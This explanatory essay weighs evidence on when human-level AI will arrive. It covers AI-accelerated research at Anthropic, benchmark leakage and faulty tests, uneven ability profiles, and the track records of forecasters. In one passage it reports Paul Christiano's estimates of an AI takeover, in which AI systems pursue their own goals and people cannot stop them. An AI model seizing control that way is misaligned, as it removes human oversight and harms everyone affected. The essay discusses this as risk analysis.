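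Doubling the pace of progress would halve the time left until human-level AI, but it doesn't show how long that time is. It could be five years instead of ten, or a hundred instead of two hundred. Even the halving assumes that the index measures whatever AI still lacks.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her reasoning runs:

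1. Models improve through better methods and through more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If the total doubles while the contribution from computation stays the same, progress on methods has to triple.
2. Researchers need computation for experiments as well as their own labour. Suppose their output is proportional to √(labour × experiments). To triple it with the same experiments, they need 3² = 9 times as much labour.
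3. Each further improvement is harder to find, which raises the figure again.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty in the first step, and about 10 times after the third step. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The figure is sensitive to the square root in the second step. If labour mattered more than experiments, so that output was proportional to labour to the power of 0.7, tripling output would take about five times the labour instead of nine. The staff reports aren't conclusive, because people judge their own speed badly. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer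 models speed programmers up, though the trial's design no longer gives reliable results.

According to METR's assessment, AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So AI had not replaced the leading human researchers even in AI research, where developers have the most experience with these tools and strong reasons to use them. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

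### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic has stated that it has met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. That statement is mainly a prediction, though it sounds like a report of what AI has done.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. In the first, it must "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. In the second, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, but the company's newest model does not seem close to that.

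On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two documents are consistent because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

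A safety rule has good reason to work this way. Benchmarks measure a model only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will react late. Anthropic has admitted that it once failed to notice an acceleration until after it had happened. But a rule designed to give early warning should sometimes give a false alarm, so the announcement is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than one based on observation. No one can score it as a forecast either, because the company doesn't name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

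Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had done so by 15 July. According to Zinner, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of 2. Zinner also said that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

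### The first-step fallacy

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that they lead to human-level AI. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success is a step towards the final goal, and Dreyfus adopted it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists it first among four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. She repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be making progress towards the Moon. The monkey has gained height and could gain more in a taller tree, but it can't get to the Moon by climbing trees.

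The comparison fits Deep Blue well, because it could do little except play chess. Language models are a weaker fit, because the same basic method has produced systems that converse, translate, write programs and prove theorems. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy included people calling OpenAI's GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. GPT-3 was a language model, like Claude, so that description looks better now than in 2021. Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and within four years a language model had passed Turing's test.

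Still, a sceptic could say that these are all text tasks and that progress on them won't lead to human-level ability. One way to test this is to watch the abilities that lag furthest behind, such as storing new long-term memories, for which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the ability profile by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon will look apt if that score stays at zero through several more generations while other scores climb, and mistaken if it rises with the rest.

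An early success can also be evidence without being proof. Its strength depends on how often such successes would occur if the goal were still far away. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 12% chance within ten years, and AI would certainly produce some impressive result if the goal were that close. If it would also produce one in 80% of the cases where the goal is further off, the result multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raises the probability to 15%. If it would do so in only 10% of those cases, the result multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to 58%.

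The question about the Riemann hypothesis is how likely AI was to prove it while remaining far from human-level at other work. Before November 2026, many people would have called that very unlikely. But early researchers thought the same about chess and were wrong, so it would be unwise to set the probability too low.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Benchmark scores are easier to doubt than proofs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time a standard measure of AI programming ability, and the best systems scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. According to Landgrebe and Smith, who cite the episode in their case against human-level AI, OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected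 correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that the answers had leaked into their training data.

Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, and tests that reject correct work make it look worse. About 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, so a system that scored 80% would be close to the maximum. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that its model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely.

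SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, uses private code to prevent leaks. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gap exists partly because the new tasks are longer and harder. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

Selective publication can inflate rankings based on people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each one's rating up or down by 10 points, the highest-rated one will on average appear about 15 points better than it is.

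A benchmark's name can also mislead. Mitchell gives the example of the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines soon beat the human score on it, and news outlets announced that they understood language better than people do, although the test covered only a narrow part of understanding. Programming tests can be similarly narrow. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Reviewers care about things these tests leave out, such as whether the next programmer can follow the code.

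These objections can't explain away a proof of an open problem. They apply better to METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, because it is based on an index of benchmarks, and METR warns that models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of them.

### Where AI still falls short

The ability profile shows how uneven AI's abilities can be. Each ability is worth up to ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
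|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving them accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. A system that can also prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no extra points, because the standard is what an educated adult can do, and hardly any can prove a new theorem. The proof extended what AI can do at its best, but human-level AI depends just as much on the areas where it scores low.

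A new employee is slow in the first week and much better after six months. A language model doesn't improve with experience in the same way, because its internal numbers are normally fixed after training. Developers work around this by having the system keep notes and read them before each task. Notes can store facts, such as a client's address, more easily than skill or judgement. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that workarounds like these can make a system seem to have an ability it still lacks.

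The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that evolution refined perception and movement over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin layer on top. People don't notice how difficult the older skills are because everyone has them. Robots also have less data to learn from, because the internet holds trillions of words of text but no comparable record of what hands feel when they tighten a screw. The results in mathematics and on Anthropic's index don't measure ability at physical work.

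**Reliability.** An unreliable system can still be excellent where checking is cheap. Suppose that each attempt at a proof succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. In 500 attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and a proof checker will pick out the one that works. A lawyer who asks the same system for a contract has no such checker. If it is right 1% of the time, the lawyer gets a good contract 1% of the time, and may learn which it was only when the case goes to court. Mathematics and programming are therefore the fields where unreliability does the least damage, and also the ones where AI has improved most. Success in them is a poor guide to how AI would do at work that only an expert can check, slowly and at some expense.

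### Ability and usefulness

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to judging AI by capability alone. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields, and they use electricity as their model. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

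They also think benchmarks make models look more useful than they are, because benchmarks cover what is easy to test. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Slow adoption is weak evidence about what a machine can do. Liability and regulation might keep hospitals from adopting a system for twenty years even if it diagnosed as well as a doctor all along. But if hospitals tried a system and gave it up because it kept making mistakes that benchmarks had missed, that would be evidence about its ability.

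Outsiders often can't tell which has happened. AI companies are a useful case because they face few of the usual obstacles. Their staff know the tools, want to use them and need no regulator's permission. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI's capabilities have become useful in practice in at least one workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this workplace is far from typical.

### Do models only recombine what they have read?

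In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots" that join pieces of language according to how often they occur together. Many critics have since argued that such systems can only recombine their training data and so can't discover anything.

The charge is true in one sense, but harmless. A proof in Lean, like a human mathematician's proof, consists of a few axioms, rules and already proved theorems arranged in a new order. Finding an arrangement that works takes ability. If a proof had 1,000 steps and only ten sensible moves at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them would fail, so no machine could find the right one by trying sequences at random.

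The charge has more content if it means that models can't get far beyond their training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes that version, at least for mathematics done with an expert's guidance. Claude had no written proof to imitate, although some of the best mathematicians in history had looked for one.

A proof can be correct without containing a deep new idea, and it isn't yet clear whether this one contains one. The first version ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. A version of 76,000 lines, about 220 times shorter, followed five days later. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would explain "the new ideas in this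 proof", since a computer check doesn't explain them. Mathematicians may find a concept that reorganises the subject, or an enormous and skilful assembly of known techniques. Only the first would show that AI can do what people most admire in great mathematicians.

The result leaves open Deutsch's condition about choosing the problem. It also doesn't test whether the same system could work productively in a field where nobody can state the goal precisely. A historian who asks why an empire fell has no equivalent of Lean for checking the answer.

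### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, think that the wait is over. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) In outline, they reason:

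1. General intelligence is a matter of having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking, because no person is perfect or knows everything, and an alien could be intelligent.
3. People judge one another to be intelligent from what they say and do.
4. By the same kind of evidence, including Turing's test and expert-level problem solving, language models qualify.

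Critics can attack the second step by distinguishing gaps in knowledge from gaps in the ability to learn. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin could learn it, but a model that can't store new memories lacks one of the means by which people fill such gaps. Defenders of the comment can answer that people with severe amnesia can't form new memories either, and nobody denies that they are intelligent. That is a good answer if the question is whether something has general intelligence, but a poor one if the question is whether it can do people's work, because someone with severe amnesia would need a great deal of help to do most jobs.

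The third step is also open to doubt. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many other things that the exam didn't test, because people's abilities tend to go together. The table of GPT-5's scores shows that a model's abilities don't always go together, so passing the same exam is weaker evidence of what else a model can do.

Hendrycks and his co-authors set a stricter standard, and GPT-5 fell well short of it. But they add up scores from ten areas, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90% and might still be unable to hold a job. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would instead give GPT-5 zero, because at least one of its scores is zero. Adding the scores probably overstates an uneven system's ability, while multiplying them probably understates it.

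Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument matters less than it seems. They believe no level of AI capability will cause sudden economic effects, so a company that announced AGI tomorrow would still face the slow work of building products and persuading people to use them.

The dispute matters for scoring predictions. Mitchell quotes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. AI reached human level about when Legg expected by the standard of the *Nature* comment, but the leading model of 2025 was little more than halfway there by the standard of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

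## What do forecasters now expect, and how accurate have they been?

Whether Legg's prediction came true depends on how "human level" is defined, and the same is true of current forecasts, which range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and many are also answering different questions.

### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and members of the public. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour.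 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

AI Impacts has run a longer series of surveys of AI researchers. The best-known results come from the 2023 round, by Grace and colleagues. Another round, in December 2024, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

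*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written in early 2026, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

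Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 drew the most attention. He heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and run things, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the three-year risk close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

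Only rows that share a label in the first column of this table concern similar events, and even those have different definitions:

| Kind of event | Event | Who answered, and when | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues), 2023 | 2047 |
| All work | Every occupation is fully automatable | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues), 2023 | 2116 |
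| AGI, definitions vary | AGI exists | Markets and computing-power models, early 2026 | 2030s |
| Desk work | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts (Forecasting Research Institute), spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Desk work | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters, same panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Desk work | AI can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
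| AI research | AI alone is worth more than the best human researchers alone | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than people at almost everything | Paul Christiano, November 2026 | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Takeover | AI systems are in control and people can't stop them | Paul Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% within a year |
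| Mathematics | AI solves a famous open problem | AI researchers (AI Impacts), December 2024 | About 2054 (happened in 2026) |

The forecasts in the desk-work rows come closest to disagreeing directly. AI that could automate all white-collar work would almost certainly meet the institute's definition of AGI, unless it cost too much to run. Yet the institute's median expert thinks AGI has only a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century, while Lifland and his co-authors think it could easily arrive next year. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the panel answered six months before METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. That estimate influenced Lifland's group more than anything else did.

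### What the dates leave out

The panel's 2050 is not the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Including the chance that it doesn't gives roughly

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050

An even chance overall requires 62.5% on the conditional scale, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-odds year is somewhere around 2057. (This treats the medians of two separate questions as if one person had given both.)

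Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's members have based their dates on a different condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a reader accepts a 50% chance before 2028 on that condition, but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to rule it out. The reader's own probability should be 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

Christiano's takeover figures depend both on whether very capable AI is built and on whether people fail to control it, so they aren't forecasts of human-level AI. Someone who expected superintelligence next year but trusted the safeguards would give a low number. Dividing his 10% by his one in three doesn't give his estimate of the takeover risk once superintelligence exists, because the one in three assumes that developers don't slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover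 risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano puts the takeover risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

His alarm does rest on recent progress. He cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. If such results stopped for a few years, he would have reason to lower his estimate.

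### How wording moves the answers

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for AI being able to do "every occupation" was 69 years later than the date for "every task". The early-2026 review attributes the later date to economic deployment, because full automation, according to the review, requires deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked only when occupations could be automated, not when they would be.

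Forecasts can also change quickly when the wording stays the same. A survey one year earlier had given 2060 for every task and 2164 for full automation, dates that were 13 and 48 years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the year between the surveys. Still, changing "task" to "occupation" in the 2023 survey shifted the date more than five times as far as the date for tasks had shifted over that year.

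The median date from the institute's experts is slightly later than Grace and colleagues' 2047, even though the institute's newer definition leaves out physical work, which might be expected to bring the date forward. But the institute also asked different people, set the bar at strong professionals and made the date conditional on arrival this century, so the comparison doesn't show that physical work is irrelevant. To isolate the effect of one phrase, researchers have to vary only that phrase and randomly assign people to the versions.

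The main question about general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car. AI could take over most office work years before any system met that standard, simply because robotic hands weren't yet good enough to assemble the car.

Some questions ask respondents to predict what a panel will later say, since no instrument measures AGI. This is a sensible way to settle a vague question, but the answers are easy to misread. Suppose a respondent is certain that a quarter of the panel will describe AI progress by 2030 as rapid. A careless summary would report that she sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, when she actually sees almost no chance that a majority will call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics pointed out an error of this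 sort, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The medians from the surveys of AI researchers also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give human-level AI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance by 2047. An analyst who averages these gets 50% and reports 2047 as the even-odds date, while one who takes the middle answer gets 40% and reports a later date.

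### Anthropic's staff and the public

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared the views of its staff with those of US adults. The two groups, polled in August, largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

The gap must therefore come mostly from beliefs about the next few years. One possible source is how fast people expect AI to improve. Suppose two people agree that AI can do a 40-hour task today, but one expects that length to double every seven months and the other every two years. The first then expects AI to do tasks of about 6,900 hours (more than three working years) by the end of 2030, while the second expects about 180 hours (a working month). A Nobel-level discovery is plausible at the first pace but unlikely at the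 second.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a similar pattern. Its groups nearly agreed on the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. They differed more on when AI would reach that reliability on eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

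The experts' answers are also odd. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so they expected the figure to more than double in eight months and then take up to four years to rise by a similar factor. They may have thought progress was about to slow, or may not have worked out what steady doubling implies. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

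The gap at Anthropic could also have explanations besides arithmetic. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to take a job at an AI company, so some staff may have been confident before they joined. Staff also know about research the public hasn't seen, and they profit if AI succeeds. Some members of the public may have imagined an actual Nobel Prize, which often comes decades after the discovery. The percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

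### The 2022 tournament

Most of the forecasts above are too recent to score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is old enough. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened in AI:

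| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

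In all four cases, AI improved faster than either group thought likely. Superforecasters were further off than experts. On the Olympiad result, superforecasters scored 0.95 and experts 0.84 under the squared-error rule, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances was bound to miss several times. The table is therefore better read as showing one large mistake than four independent ones. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

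The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both cases, as they had been about AI, but here their optimism made them less accurate. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

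Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, though it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The organisers had also hoped that participants would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed its views much.

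### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate programming and then their own research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its writers knew that a scenario this detailed was almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

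They have graded it themselves, mainly by comparing the real pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. A score of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the pace for 2025 at about 65%. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
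| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the measures. They averaged within categories first, so that seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate the other eight. Treating all fifteen equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of a corrected version of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error.

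In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress may explain the increase, but so may the group's removal of some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had come out badly. Among the events the group graded, the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies, held up well. The group counts as a miss the account of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to computing power. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

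Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that by November AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which would put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's uncertain estimate is too high.

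*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that the forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates for AGI later over 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but a date that moves by more than a year in a single quarter shouldn't be treated as accurate to within a year.

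### Too slow or too fast?

The 421 people who forecast 2025 for AI Digest did better on AI than the tournament's forecasters had, with only a year to look ahead. Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
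| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were among the most optimistic forecasters about the speed of AI progress. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Some may have started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

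Forecast errors grew in 2026. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the forecasts from the institute's panel. AI scored 94% by September 2026. Todd had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

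Todd says he made errors because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable, but the faster trend continued.

Recent errors in forecasting AI's abilities and revenue have mostly been underestimates. The exceptions came mainly from the most optimistic forecasters. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures for 2025, and Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were also a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Forecasts of AI's wider effects don't fit this pattern. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern, while most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

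### From three years to thirty

So far, there is little evidence that the people who did best on these questions are more reliable about the date of human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

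Forecasters can agree on how AI will score on benchmarks but disagree about what those scores imply. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. If both had predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a result of 41% would make them equally accurate and wouldn't favour either one's date for AGI.

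Short-term forecasts are also easier, which can make forecasters look more skilled than they are. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any year. Someone who knows nothing about its causes and always predicts that it will continue will be right 81% of the time over two years, but only 7% of the time over 25 years. The simple rule of extending current trends did well in the tournament for much the same reason, since many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

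AI has often reached benchmarks earlier than forecasters predicted, so they have good reason to move their forecasts for next year's benchmarks earlier. It is far less clear that they should move a 2050 date for human-level AI forward by the same proportion. Existing benchmarks may not test the obstacles that matter for that longer forecast, and researchers in the 1960s made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon.

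The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

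## What besides evidence shapes confidence about human-level AI?

Two forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes come less from technical facts than from philosophical views about history and technology. Other critics call confidence about future AI a kind of faith, or suspect that people believe what is in their interest to believe.

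### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini ask whether AGI will transform society, which is a slightly different question from whether anyone will build it. They call people who expect this "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp in two:

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformationalists** | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely but not guaranteed (Bostrom) |
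| **Sceptics** | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | People can try, but the transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) |

A "strong" sceptic in this sense doesn't have to be sure that AGI will never come. Acemoglu, for example, limits his estimates of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions:

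1. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and could they tell if they had?
2. How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady pace or stagnate?

They think nobody can settle these questions scientifically. That is too pessimistic about the second and third. For example, Farmer and Lafond tested thousands of old forecasts and measured how quickly errors grow as people predict further ahead, which helps answer the second.

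On the third question, Fisher and Severini argue that progress accelerates if innovations outpace bottlenecks (problems in one area that hold back progress in others) and stagnates if the reverse happens. They cite a 2020 estimate that research productivity, the progress each researcher makes, halves about every 13 years, which means the number of researchers has to double in that time to keep progress steady. AI systems that do research could increase research labour much faster than that, or they could run into bottlenecks that extra labour doesn't remove. Either result would show up in data like METR's on the pace of progress at Anthropic, so the third question is at least partly about facts, even if people base their expectations on their view of history before the data arrive.

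### Old assumptions in survey results

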